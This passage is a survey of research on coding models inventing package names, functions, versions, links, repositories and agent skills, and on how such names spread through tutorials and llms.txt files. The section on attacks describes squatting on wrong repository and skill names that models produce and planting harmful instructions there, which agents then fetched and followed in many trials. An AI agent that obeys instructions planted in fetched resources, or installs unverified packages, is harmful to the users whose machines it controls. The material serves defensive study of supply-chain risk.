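If chance explains only a small part, the rest must come from what the models have learned. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes programming questions, sorts errors by their likely origin. A model may recall its training data incorrectly, repeat something false from that data, or make something up. Spracklen and colleagues looked for several such origins in the Python names invented by the models they tested.

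The first experiment compared recent topics with older ones. Half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow questions asked in 2023 or packages popular that year, and the other half from earlier years. All 16 models invented packages more often on the recent prompts. One sentence in the final paper gives a 10% higher rate "for older data versus more recent data", but this is evidently a slip, because the rest of the passage and its summary say the opposite. It is unclear whether the 10% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

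The five models that Churilov tested came out between October 2025 and March 2026, so their training data very probably included 2023. All five still did worse on the 2023 prompts than on older ones. The pooled rate was 3.10% for the recent Stack Overflow questions and 2.28% for the older ones. For machine-written tasks, the rates were 5.44% and 4.79%. The gap in these models is therefore unlikely to come from training that ended before some of the recent packages became known.

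The seen-once argument is a better explanation. People have had less time to write tutorials and forum answers about a package that became popular in 2023 than about one from 2013, so a model may have seen the newer package only a few times. Neither study tested this directly by counting how often the training data mentioned each package. Another possible explanation is that the recent prompts cover harder or more specialized subjects.

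Deleted packages accounted for very few of the names that models seemed to invent. A model could learn a name from old documentation and keep recommending it after the package was deleted. Spracklen and colleagues used download records to find 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but were gone by January 2024. Only 133 of these, far fewer than the researchers had expected, appeared among the 76,489 distinct Python names classed as invented, or 0.17%. The search would have missed packages deleted before 2020, but those would have to be very common in model output to change the conclusion.

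Confusion between programming languages may explain more. Of the same 76,489 names, 6,705 (8.7%) belonged to real JavaScript packages on npm. Registries for eight other languages or platforms accounted for only 663 names, led by R (293) and Rust (181). Java and Go had no matches, but this is weak evidence because their package names normally include a web domain or an organization's identifier and would rarely match a Python-style name.

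The 8.7% is probably too high an estimate of how often models confuse npm packages with Python ones, because npm listed several million packages at the time and an invented Python name could match one by accident. The paper does not give the share of random but plausible names that also exist on npm, which would be a useful comparison. Even if every match were a real mix-up, deleted packages and other languages together would explain less than 10% of the distinct names.

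### How the wording of a question matters

The wording of a prompt can encourage a model to invent a package. *Names Can Hurt* used 300 short, handwritten Python requests in 18 groups. About 140 were ordinary tasks, 55 called for obscure packages, and 105 were meant to mislead the model. Some of these misleading prompts named a package that did not exist. Others used suggestive wording, such as a request for the newest and most capable library for some purpose.

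After a second attempt, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, still had a nonexistent or suspicious-looking package in its answers to 0% to 10% of routine prompts and 40% to 73% of prompts designed as bait. These failure rates differ from the rates of invented packages that other studies measure. The second attempt ran at a higher temperature, which may have made it less likely to succeed.

Many of the groups were small. The data engineering group had no failures in 20 prompts, but that is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. More importantly, the groups differed in subject and difficulty as well as wording. The large gap between them shows that the choice of prompts can change a result several-fold, but not how much of the change is due to wording. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only the wording.

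Naming a fictional package in the prompt did not always lead the model to suggest a nonexistent one. In one group of ten such prompts, the model used the exact name once and a similar name, which the detector also flagged, three times. It used real packages in the other six. *Refusing the Impossible*, however, found that most prompts with a fictional npm package caused nearly every model to fail. The two studies used different languages and prompts and defined failure differently, so the size of this effect remains uncertain.

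Another reason a request for the newest library may cause trouble is that it steers the model towards the packages its training data covers least. Both the theory and the results on recent topics suggest that errors are more likely for such packages.

### Why different models invent the same name

Models mostly invent different names, but all five in Churilov's study produced the same 104. Churilov suggests two possible reasons and tests neither.

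The first explanation is that the models learned from the same documentation. AI companies collect much of the same public text, including tutorials and forum posts that often call a package by its import name or an informal name. A model trained on thousands of examples of `import cv2` might then write `pip install cv2`, as people do. In this case the documentation may be correct, and the model's mistake is to use the import name in an install command.

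Churilov's original list of universal names gives this some indirect support. It included 26 correct import names, so all five models had clearly learned the same import names from somewhere. But that only shows that the models share correct knowledge. Connecting it with the 104 remaining names would require searching the training data for them, which outsiders cannot do for the commercial models.

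Shared data also does not explain why Anthropic's two models have so few invented names in common. Churilov cannot tell whether the much larger overlap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini comes from similar training data or from similar ways of forming names.

*Names Can Hurt* seems to support the opposite conclusion. When Llama 3.1 8B failed, the researchers passed the prompt to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases, often with the same names. They attribute this to the two models' shared training. But one model had already failed on all of these prompts, and some of them contained a fictional name that both models could copy. The study didn't include a model from another family for comparison, so the result could just as well mean that the prompts were hard.

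Churilov also suggests that models apply naming conventions too widely. The example is `@ember/service` and three similar import names from the Ember web framework, which look like installable npm packages. These four names account for 148 of the 209 references to universal npm names.

It is a weak example, because importing `@ember/service` is correct. Churilov excluded correct import names only for Python, so this import would still count as an invented package. Some of the 148 references, perhaps most, may therefore be correct.

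Churilov uses a similar idea to explain why the newer models do worse in Python than in JavaScript. Python package names mix several styles and often differ from import names, which gives a model more ways to build a plausible but wrong name. The earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues found the opposite, which Churilov says they attributed to npm's larger and more fragmented collection of names. Both explanations are reasonable, but each was proposed after the result was known.

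Of the 104 universal names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, and these account for 58% of the references to universal names. This similarity could come from slight errors in recalling real names, from informal names copied from tutorials, or from chance, so it does not establish the cause either.

A third possibility is that the name comes from the prompt. All five models received the same prompts, and a machine-written prompt can itself contain a misleading name. Spracklen and colleagues published an example prompt for creating a rate limiter for Flask, a Python web framework, "using the 'limiter' library". The well-known package for this is Flask-Limiter. Given such a prompt, the models could all produce the same wrong name without having learned it from the same documentation. Checking whether the universal names appear in the prompts that produced them would show how often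 this happened, without requiring access to training data.

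## Experiments on invented functions, versions, links and repositories

Researchers have tested models for invented functions, version numbers, links and repositories less often than for invented package names. Many of these tests count ordinary mistakes together with inventions.

### Functions and parameters

A model can make up a function or its parameters, which are the inputs the function takes. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require one particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt includes the import lines, some variables and a comment describing what the next line should do, and stops just before the function call.

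The researchers checked each call without connecting to a cloud service. They used the official documentation to build a stub, an empty function with the same parameters as the real one. Microsoft's `delete_blobs`, for example, requires a parameter that specifies which files to delete. If the model leaves out that parameter or adds one that the function doesn't have, the call does not fit the stub and counts as invalid. A call with the right parameters but the wrong values still passes.

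They also counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. The table shows the share of valid calls for four of the twelve models they tested.

| Model | Functions with over 100 appearances | 11 to 100 appearances | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
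| StarCoder2 3B | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |

The result fits the seen-once argument that models do worst on what they have rarely seen, which the package studies did not test directly. The counts are most meaningful for StarCoder2, which was trained on The Stack v2 itself, and are only a rough guide for GPT-4o, whose training data is not public.

A second experiment showed that much of the models' difficulty came from not knowing the function's parameters. StarCoder2 3B made valid calls in 41.8% of tasks on its own, in 52.7% when the prompt named the right function, and in 86.8% when the prompt also listed that function's parameters.

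Some of the invalid calls misused a real function or used the wrong one for the task, so GPT-4o's 61% failure rate on rare functions is higher than the rate at which it invented functions. The models are now old, so the gap between common and rare functions is more informative than the exact percentages.

*Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) covers newer packages and seven programming languages. Its benchmark asks a model to fill a gap in a piece of code, given the code before and after it. Each gap has a correct answer and a false one, which differ in a single method (a function that belongs to an object), parameter, variable or import. For example, a false answer might use the plausible but nonexistent pandas method `df.remove_nulls()` to remove empty values from a table. The researchers ran both versions and kept the pair only if the correct one worked and the false one stopped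 with the expected error.

Even running the code doesn't expose some inventions. Many Python functions accept extra parameters without raising an error, so an invented one may have no effect. This is why only 22 of the benchmark's 1,951 examples are Python examples of invented parameters.

The best of the 11 open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, passed on 84.5% of the gaps. Few of its failures matched the false version that the researchers had prepared, since only about 1% of its answers were closer to that version than to the correct one. The researchers selected examples that had fooled other models, so these figures do not measure how often models fail in everyday programming.

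The same model did worst on imports, passing 77.1% of the gaps that tested them and 85% to 91% of the others. Imports were also the hardest type of error overall when eight models judged finished code. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, assessed both versions correctly in 92.1% of all pairs, 98.1% of pairs with variables and 83.4% of pairs with imports. This is probably because the surrounding code shows whether a variable exists, but a model has to remember what a library contains.

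Other researchers have used tasks that were not chosen to mislead models. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, gave six mostly older models three existing sets of Python tasks and reported nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. But they counted all type errors, which also occur when a program passes the wrong kind of value to a real function, so the true range for invented features is probably lower.

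They also tested static analysis tools, which check code without running it by comparing each call with a description of the library. These tools caught between 14% and 85% of the library errors, depending on the model and the tasks. Such checks are difficult in Python because a variable can hold a table at one point and a number later, so the tool can't always determine which methods are available.

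Tests that check a single call can miss made-up code around it. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) examines how models rewrite code to use a different function. The model may name the new function correctly but make up the code that prepares its inputs or uses its result. CloudAPIBench would not catch this, because it checks only the first call the model writes.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Zhuo and colleagues, who labelled 3,892 misused methods and 2,560 misused parameters by hand. These counts do not show how common such errors are, because calculating a rate also requires the number of correct calls.

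### Version numbers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested the version numbers that models give for packages. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. In one part of the study, they told the models to add a comment with a version number next to each imported package, then looked up each version in PyPI's release history.

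In one study, 2,998 of 26,691 package uses (11.23%) had a version that matched no release. But the models gave a version in only about 20,000 of those uses, so roughly 15% of the versions they gave matched no release.

The ranking also depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all package uses or only of the versions given. Qwen3-30B, a small open model from Alibaba, has the lowest error rate in the paper's text, at 7.32% of all package uses. But it gave a version only 27% of the time, and 20.6% of those versions were wrong, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.4 had the lowest share of wrong versions at 8.7%, followed by two open models, Kimi-K2.5 (10.1%) and MiniMax-M2.5 (12.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro (13.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (14.4%) were slightly higher.

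Models from different companies often recommended version 4.8.0 of opencv-python, which does not exist. The package's real version numbers have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76. In 241 of the 2,998 cases, the problem was the package name. The lookup used an import name that PyPI did not recognize, sometimes because of a gap in the researchers' own conversion table.

An invented version is usually less dangerous than an invented package. Only a package's maintainers can publish new versions of it, so the user normally just gets an installation error.

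Six models recommended version 2.2.5 of numpy, which came out in April 2025, after the stated end of their training data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models inferred a plausible next version number from earlier ones. This is convincing for Llama 4 Scout, because Meta released that model at the start of the same month. For four of the others, the researchers got the end date by asking the model. Models often get this date wrong, so some of the four may have seen the release in training.

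The requested format strongly affected whether models gave versions. GPT-5.4 gave them for 95% of packages when the version went in a comment, but for only 6% when it went in a separate requirements file. A reader's chance of seeing a false version therefore depends on the type of document as well as the model.

### Compatibility, maintenance and licences

Recommending a version implies that it works with the rest of the code. To test this, Wang and colleagues installed all the packages from each answer in a fresh copy of Python 3.12 and ran a type checker on the code. When models gave versions in comments, the share of answers that passed ranged from 19.7% (MiniMax-M2.5) to 63.2% (GPT-5.4).

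Failed installation was the most common problem for every model. Often, two of the recommended packages needed conflicting versions of a third. Other recommended versions were real but poor choices, because they were so old that they relied on a module that Python 3.12 no longer includes.

A type checker can also reject code that would run. The researchers therefore gave the models 724 other tasks that came with tests, and the models passed 6.5% to 48.6% of them. Mistakes in the code itself may have caused some of the failures, although a follow-up experiment traced the installation failures to the choice of versions. None of these experiments measured how often models make false statements about compatibility, such as that a package works with a certain Python release.

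The evidence on maintenance is similarly indirect. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) checked whether packages recommended by four models were marked as deprecated in the registry, meaning that their owners no longer support them. Between 2.6% and 4.7% were. This measures how often models recommend abandoned packages, but a model could recommend one without claiming that it is still maintained.

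Licences have received even less attention. Li and Gao propose a tool that would look up a package's actual licence, but they report no results for licences. A brief literature search found no other direct test of how often models get licences wrong. Neither study tests claims about who maintains a project or how popular it is.

### Other components that code can load

Li and Gao divide eleven supply-chain threats into three groups: invented components, components with known security flaws, and outdated components. Five of the eleven involve nonexistent packages, web domains, GitHub accounts, plugins and plugin versions.

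The plugins are for GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and tests software. A project's configuration file lists the plugins it needs, and GitHub Actions downloads and runs them. A made-up plugin can therefore lead to the same kind of attack as a made-up package.

The researchers collected questions from Stack Overflow and asked each one in its original form, then as requests for a code example, for one package and for five packages. These and requests for GitHub Actions configuration files made up 439,138 prompts. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, all now old.

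| What the model named | Share that did not exist |
|---|---|
| Packages | 33.0% to 52.8% |
| GitHub accounts | 5.8% to 18.0% |
| Web domains | 1.7% to 3.4% |
| GitHub Actions plugins | 70.3% to 96.0% |
| Versions of plugins | 2.2% to 9.1% |

The package rates are high partly because half of the programming prompts required packages. For PHP, models also often gave only one part of the mandatory two-part name.

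The plugin rates need even more caution. If the researchers counted each distinct plugin once, a real plugin that appeared in thousands of files would have the same weight as an invented one that appeared once. They also changed questions about other services into questions about GitHub Actions, which may have no plugin for the task. Only 15% to 35% of the accounts behind the missing plugins were open to outsiders.

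Some of the missing domains had once been real. One had belonged to the project behind an npm package that people still download, but the domain's registration had expired. A stranger can buy an expired domain, so the risk is the same as with an invented one, but the model may have learned the address from old documentation.

Invented packages also appeared in links to content delivery networks (CDNs), which distribute copies of files from many locations. A web page can use such a link to load a script from an npm package without anyone installing it. Li and Gao found 24 invented packages in CDN links from GPT-4o-mini, 37 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 184 and 200 from the two Llama models. Whoever registers one of these names on npm controls the script that the page loads, and a defender who checks only install commands would miss the link.

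Links can also fail when the domain is real. In the generated code, between 13% and 23% of links to outside resources, mainly scripts and style sheets, pointed to missing files on working websites. Outsiders cannot claim these addresses, and a single check cannot show whether the file was ever there.

### Web addresses

The largest test of invented web addresses is *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, in areas such as technology, finance and government, to two small commercial models from 2025. It used three temperature settings and collected 2.1 million different addresses.

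According to the report, 809,455 of these addresses (37%) led to domains that did not exist, but its own breakdown contradicts this. About half of the 809,455 were made-up pages on real domains, and another 39.5% were made-up subdomains, such as "billing" added in front of a company's real address. Only 10.8%, or about 87,600 addresses, had an unregistered main domain.

Outsiders can normally register only the last kind. Unit 42 also counts about 250,000 domains that were open to registration, which is impossible if only 87,600 addresses contained such a domain. The report does not explain the discrepancy, so the smaller figure is the safer guide to the risk.

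Unit 42 used adversarial prompts, written to exploit known weaknesses such as models' tendency to accept false premises. One asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, as if the public could expect to find one. The researchers also discarded responses in which the model gave no address or could not answer. The 37% is therefore a percentage of the distinct addresses collected, and it does not measure how often an ordinary question leads to a bad link.

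Unregistered main domains made up about 4% of all the addresses. This is close to the 1.7% to 3.4% of domains that Li and Gao found with programming questions, although the two studies used different models and calculated their percentages from different totals. Lowering the temperature, which reduces randomness, helped only a little, as it did with package names. At the lowest temperature, 34.6% of the addresses failed, compared with 43.1% at the highest.

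Unit 42 then watched for new registrations. In five cases, somebody registered a domain 23 to 51 days after one of the models had first produced it. One of these domains hosted a fake version of a postal service's marketplace, designed to steal payment details. The attacker had used an AI coding assistant to build the site, and Unit 42 presents this as evidence that the domain name also came from a model's predictable guess.

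That does not follow, because the assistant could have helped with the code without choosing the name. Attackers have long combined a brand with words such as "login" or "business", and a list of up to 250,000 names is likely to contain some matches. The report also gives no example of a victim who reached one of these sites through a model's answer.

### Repositories

A GitHub repository's address consists of its owner's account name and the repository's name. People often remember only the repository's name. If they ask a coding agent to clone the repository (copy it to their computer), the agent has to work out the owner.

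Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested how often models name the wrong owner for a repository. They call the attack that exploits this error HalluSquatting. They gave six models only the name of each of 15 repositories and asked for a command to clone it, repeating each request 100 times. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of responses for ten projects that were new in 2025 and popular on GitHub, and in 0.9% of responses for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018.

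The researchers attribute the gap to training data that ended before the new projects appeared. That probably explains much of it, but the older projects were also more popular. Each had at least 184,000 GitHub stars, while the new ones had between about 8,000 and 51,000. The study included no older, less popular projects, so it cannot separate the effects of age and popularity.

Some answers that gave the wrong owner led to a real repository with the same or a similar name, and others contained an obvious placeholder such as "username". In 27% of the responses about new projects, the owner's account did not exist and an outsider could have registered it.

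Different models sometimes gave the same wrong owner. For two of the ten new projects, all six models produced the same unregistered address, often many times. In Li and Gao's study, by contrast, the four models shared less than 1% of the GitHub accounts they invented. The prompts may explain the difference. Li and Gao asked general programming questions, which left the models free to name any project, while Spira and colleagues named the project, so the models had to guess only the owner.

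The paper's abstract gives an error rate of "up to 85%" for cloning repositories, but many individual results were worse. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a new project and a model, the model never named the right owner. The 85% most closely matches GPT-5.2's average of 85.7% across the new projects. A maximum also doesn't show that most models made no mistakes on the famous projects.

These rates came from models answering without tools, and coding agents can do better. In Cursor's command-line agent, four of six models often searched the web first and gave the wrong owner in 1.5% to 8% of runs on the new projects. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on those projects, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched less often and was wrong in 71.5% of runs.

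The wording of a request could determine whether an agent searched. In a test with five repositories, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when researchers told it to clone a project, and it named the wrong owner in 12%. When they asked it to print the command for cloning the project, it searched in 2% of runs and named the wrong owner in 98%. A user who wants a command to paste into a tutorial may therefore get a much worse answer than one who tells the agent to clone the project.

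### Agent skills

An agent skill is a file of instructions that a coding agent loads to carry out a kind of task. ClawHub is a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills for the personal assistant OpenClaw and similar programs. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it chose a name that did not belong to any skill on ClawHub.

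The main cause differed from the one for repositories. One of the skills was the second most downloaded on ClawHub, so it was not obscure. In some cases, the assistant dropped a word from the name the user had typed. In others, it built an install name from the title on the skill's web page, which differed from the real install name. This resembles the confusion between package names and import names in Python.

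The abstract's figure of "up to 100%" for skills applies to individual skills with ten failures in ten attempts, a result that would not be unusual even if the true failure rate were 80%. More importantly, the researchers chose skills that had two naming problems they had already noticed in earlier trials. The 127 failures show that these problems are serious where they occur, but not how often an assistant would fail on a typical skill.

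### From a wrong name to a working attack

The researchers also tested whether a wrong repository or skill could give an outsider control of an agent. They registered some of the names the models had produced and put harmless copies of the original projects under them. To test an attack, they added harmful instructions or code and then gave the agents ordinary requests.

The repository experiments covered six coding assistants, some in more than one configuration. In the full attack, the agent fetches the wrong resource and then follows the instructions in it. This worked in 20% to 65% of attempts with repositories, depending on the assistant and the type of attack, and in 40% to 100% of attempts with skills.

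According to the paper's ethics and limitations sections, the public resources were harmless and the harmful material stayed on the researchers' own computer. The description of the repository experiment is less clear, since it mentions briefly placing the attack material in the registered repository. Either way, the researchers made all the test requests themselves, so the success rates do not show how many real users would be affected.

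Because the public copies were harmless, the attacks also did not have to pass the platforms' malware checks. ClawHub told the researchers that registering a name would not be enough for an attack, because it scans skills and blocks malicious ones. It agreed that wrong names were a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. GitHub replied that letting people create repositories under available names was expected behaviour, and did not treat the reported problem as a security flaw.

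## False claims found in published documentation and tutorials

Most of the errors described so far appeared in tests, where only the researchers saw them. When someone publishes a model's answer, any errors in it can reach people who never used the model and may not know that one was involved. According to Durnas, Alibaba put an install command for huggingface-cli, a package that models had invented, in the README (introductory page) of one of its public repositories.

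### How react-codeshift spread

The best-documented case is react-codeshift, an invented npm package name that appears to combine the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Both are tools for running codemods, programs that rewrite old code to suit a newer version of a library. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido, traced the invented name to its origin.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes a search that began in July 2025 for unpublished package names in documentation. The `npx` command runs a program from an npm package and, if the package isn't on the computer, downloads it once the user agrees. Eriksen scanned the README files and scripts of npm packages for commands that start with `npx`, and in December extended the search to GitHub.

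On GitHub, react-codeshift appeared in more than 200 repositories. The earliest mention was in a commit (a saved set of changes) made to the wshobson/agents repository on 17 October 2025. The commit added 47 agent skills, which Eriksen describes as written by a language model and apparently not reviewed. At least two of them, on modernizing React code and on upgrading dependencies, included commands to run react-codeshift. The commands gave paths to files inside the package, in the style of real codemods. The paths were invented, like the package name, but they made the instructions look as if someone had copied them from working documentation.

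Eriksen treats it as fact that a model made up the name, while Durnas writes more cautiously that "we can guess" what happened. Neither identifies the model or the prompt, or reports a test in which a model produced the name again. A model is still a much more likely source than a person mixing up two similar tools, because the name arrived in a batch of 47 generated files along with several invented file paths.

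Other people then copied the skills. About 100 of the copies were forks (complete copies of a repository made through GitHub), with the skill still in its original folder. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories. A few people had moved it to other folders, one had translated it into Japanese, and one had replaced `npx` with `bunx`, a similar command that downloads from the same registry. The count had reached 237 repositories, none of them a major project, by 14 January 2026, when Eriksen published an empty package under the name to keep attackers from taking it.

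The original skill seems to have been corrected since. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated security audit dated 7 March, lists commands for jscodeshift and codemod. Forks do not receive corrections until their owners update them, so some copies may still contain the old command.

### Why 237 copies are one piece of evidence

Suppose a developer comes across react-codeshift and thinks it equally likely to be real or invented. The developer then finds a tutorial that uses it, and its author is ten times as likely to mention a real package as an invented one. The odds that the package is real rise from 1:1 to 10:1. Two more tutorials, written independently by equally careful authors, would raise the odds to 1,000:1.

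If the other two tutorials are forks of the first, the odds stay at 10:1. Forking a repository on GitHub copies every file, so a fork contains the package's name whether or not the package exists. The same is true of 236 forks. The Japanese translation adds no evidence either, even if it looks independent, because translators normally leave commands unchanged. If nobody tested the original tutorial's commands, its factor should be much smaller than ten.

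Researchers face the same problem when they count errors. A survey of GitHub would record 237 fabrications here if it counted repositories, but only one if it counted origins. The larger number shows defenders in how many places an agent might read the command. It doesn't measure how often models invent the name, because all the copies come from one batch of generated text.

Eriksen could establish the common origin because Git, the system that stores the files, keeps a dated history of changes, and because so many copies had kept the same folder names. Tutorials and forum answers rarely have such a history, so someone who finds the same wrong command on five blogs often can't tell whether five authors made the same mistake or four copied from one.

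### Who downloaded the package

The name react-codeshift appeared in 237 repositories, and most of the copying happened before the package existed. Some press reports say that all 237 repositories downloaded it, which Eriksen's account does not support. npm recorded about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen published the package, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. That is about 86 in total, or fewer than one per repository.

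Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to registry mirrors and security scanners, which fetch every new package automatically. Other placeholder packages usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day and none afterwards, so Eriksen concludes that the later trickle of downloads came from agents following the skills.

This is plausible, but it rests on 12 downloads, and npm's public counts do not show who made them. A person may have pasted the command, or a scanner may have downloaded the package late. Even if all 12 came from agents, some of them might have made up the name without reading the skill.

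### Wrong names in llms.txt files

The react-codeshift skills came from an individual's repository, but wrong names also appear in companies' official documentation, including the llms.txt files they publish for AI systems. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, proposed this format in September 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). The short file summarizes a website and lists its most important pages, so that a model doesn't have to parse the site's HTML. Many sites also publish a longer version called llms-full.txt. On sites about software, either file may include installation commands.

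In August 2026, Alon Hertz and other researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, reported an audit of these files. The security specialist Bruce Schneier writes in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) that they scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. Of the 8,265 files they found, 120 (about 1.5%) pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered. Each of the 120 was on a different site, so the problem affected about 1.9% of the domains.

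Other accounts give different numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 8,565 files and 237 references. The 237 references are probably individual names, about two for each of the 120 files, and the match with the number of react-codeshift repositories is probably a coincidence. The 300-file difference in the total may be a typo and hardly changes the percentages.

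The 1.9% cannot be compared with the rates at which models invent packages. Many llms.txt files presumably contain no installation commands, and these count as free of errors. For a comparable rate, the researchers would have to report how many package names they checked and leave out the domain names.

### What happened when researchers claimed the names

The researchers then registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages that contacted the researchers' server when installed. 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*, reports that the first contact came within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company. A second such company followed within the hour. Schneier mentions a few dozen more installations, some at other Fortune 500 companies and some at startups. The researchers have not named any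 of the companies.

The packages also recorded the chain of programs that led to each installation. These records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes, so they are much stronger evidence of agent activity than the download counts for react-codeshift.

The published accounts do not include the number of installations that came from agents. Some of the earliest may have been automated scans, which appear from Eriksen's figures to be common on a new package's first day. A record of the programs involved also does not show where an agent found the name. An agent might have found it in the llms.txt file, another page of the same documentation or a configuration file that a colleague wrote months earlier.

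In a separate experiment that addressed part of this gap, researchers tested five model configurations in two command-line agents and gave some of them tasks that mentioned only a vendor's name. According to 三村, the agent sometimes looked for the vendor's documentation by itself, found the instructions and installed the unregistered package. The accounts give no success rate, so it is unclear how often this happens.

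Hertz explains the result by saying that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them". People have some reason to do the same, since a company's own website is normally the best place to find out how to install its software.

### Stale, mistaken or made up

The audit found names that nobody owned, but a model had not necessarily invented them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists hallucinated documentation as one possible cause, alongside human error, copying mistakes and packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned. Tom's Hardware describes references to packages that no longer exist, do not exist yet, are mistyped or have moved. Neither article gives a count for any of these causes.

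Some of the references were certainly out of date. The researchers found expired domains, and abandoned subdomains on hosting services such as Render, Vercel, Fly and Netlify, that must have worked at some point. In an interview that a reader quotes below Schneier's post, Hertz describes a similar danger, in which a company writes a correct instruction, the package or domain behind it is later abandoned, and somebody else claims it. This can happen without a model making anything up.

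The audit also found a package name that someone had already exploited. Clerk, a company that provides login systems, had published instructions for running one of its tools with `npx`. The instructions used the tool's command name, which was different from the name of its package. When `npx` can't find a command on the computer, it looks on npm for a package with the same name as the command, and Clerk had never published one. Someone else had, and that package sent information about the user's computer to an outside server. Clerk has since changed its instructions to name the correct package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`.

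This is close to the confusion between package names and import names in Python. The command name was real, so a model did not invent it, although either a person or a model could have written the faulty instruction. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious software, appears to describe the same package. It is dated 24 July 2026, more than a month before the press covered the audit, and labels the package a typosquat. That label is doubtful too, because a user could reach the package without misspelling anything.

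Researchers could sort many of the 120 files by cause. Registry records can show that a package once existed and that its owner deleted it. Archived copies of a website can show when a name first appeared there, and a name that was already on the site in 2020 did not come from ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. Asking today's models for the same instructions would be less informative, because a model that gave the same wrong name might have learned it from the company's website. Until someone sorts them, anywhere from none to most of the 120 files could contain something a model invented.

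### Who writes these files

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a large archive of the web, analysed 584,107 llms.txt files collected in July 2026 and found that 68% followed a template. Wix, a website builder, had produced 41% of all the files. Most of the other templated files came from plugins that help websites appear in search results.

A plugin generates these files from a template, which normally only rearranges content already on the site. If a tutorial there contains an invented package name, the plugin may repeat it in a summary or link description, but it is unlikely to introduce a new one.

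Signs of chatbot use were much rarer, appearing in about 1.4% of the files, or roughly 8,400. The most common was an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]". In 287 files, Common Crawl found citation markers that ChatGPT leaves in copied answers. The true share of chatbot-written files must be higher than 1.4%, because careful copying leaves no trace. In its full report, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, Common Crawl calls the files without a template "human-authored", but that group can also include text copied from a chatbot.

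Neither figure can be applied to the 120 files from the audit. Common Crawl mostly sampled ordinary websites, including those of restaurants, churches and small businesses. It could attribute only 0.47% of its files to documentation platforms and could not identify the producer of another third. Installation commands are probably concentrated in these two groups.

Common Crawl checked one kind of factual claim in the files, but did not check package names. The text of 32 files denied access to Common Crawl's own web crawler. Only a site's robots.txt file can do that, so the researchers looked up the robots.txt files of all 32 sites. They could not check one, and none of the other 31 blocked the crawler from the whole site.

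Most of these files only stated a wish, but the one on proform.com contained a claim that could be checked. It listed the crawler as blocked in the site's robots.txt "as of June 2026", but the robots.txt that Common Crawl retrieved in August allowed every crawler. Common Crawl concludes that the description had become outdated. It may equally have been wrong from the start, and an archived copy of the robots.txt from June would show which explanation is right.

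### Who reads them

Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for analysing web traffic, found that 97% of the llms.txt files it studied received no requests in May 2026. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, examined 137,210 domains that use the company's analytics service, of which about 38,000 (28%) published an llms.txt file. The other 1,100 or so files received about 22,000 requests. Software that audits websites for search engines made more of these requests than any other category. AI agents and the services that support them made 10.5%, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ranked second among the named AI tools.

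At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with the installations that Pandex observed. If the 120 files were typical of Ahrefs' sample, only three or four would receive any requests in a month. Yet Pandex registered only a handful of names and recorded dozens of installations, the first within minutes.

The difference between the samples probably explains much of this. Pandex looked at large companies, some of which publish software that many programmers use, while Ahrefs looked at its own customers, most of whom have no particular reason to attract coding agents. Linehan also found that AI tools never requested an llms.txt file that did not exist, which suggests they fetch one only after a link or a user has pointed them to it. Agents working with a company's software are likely to find such links in its documentation.

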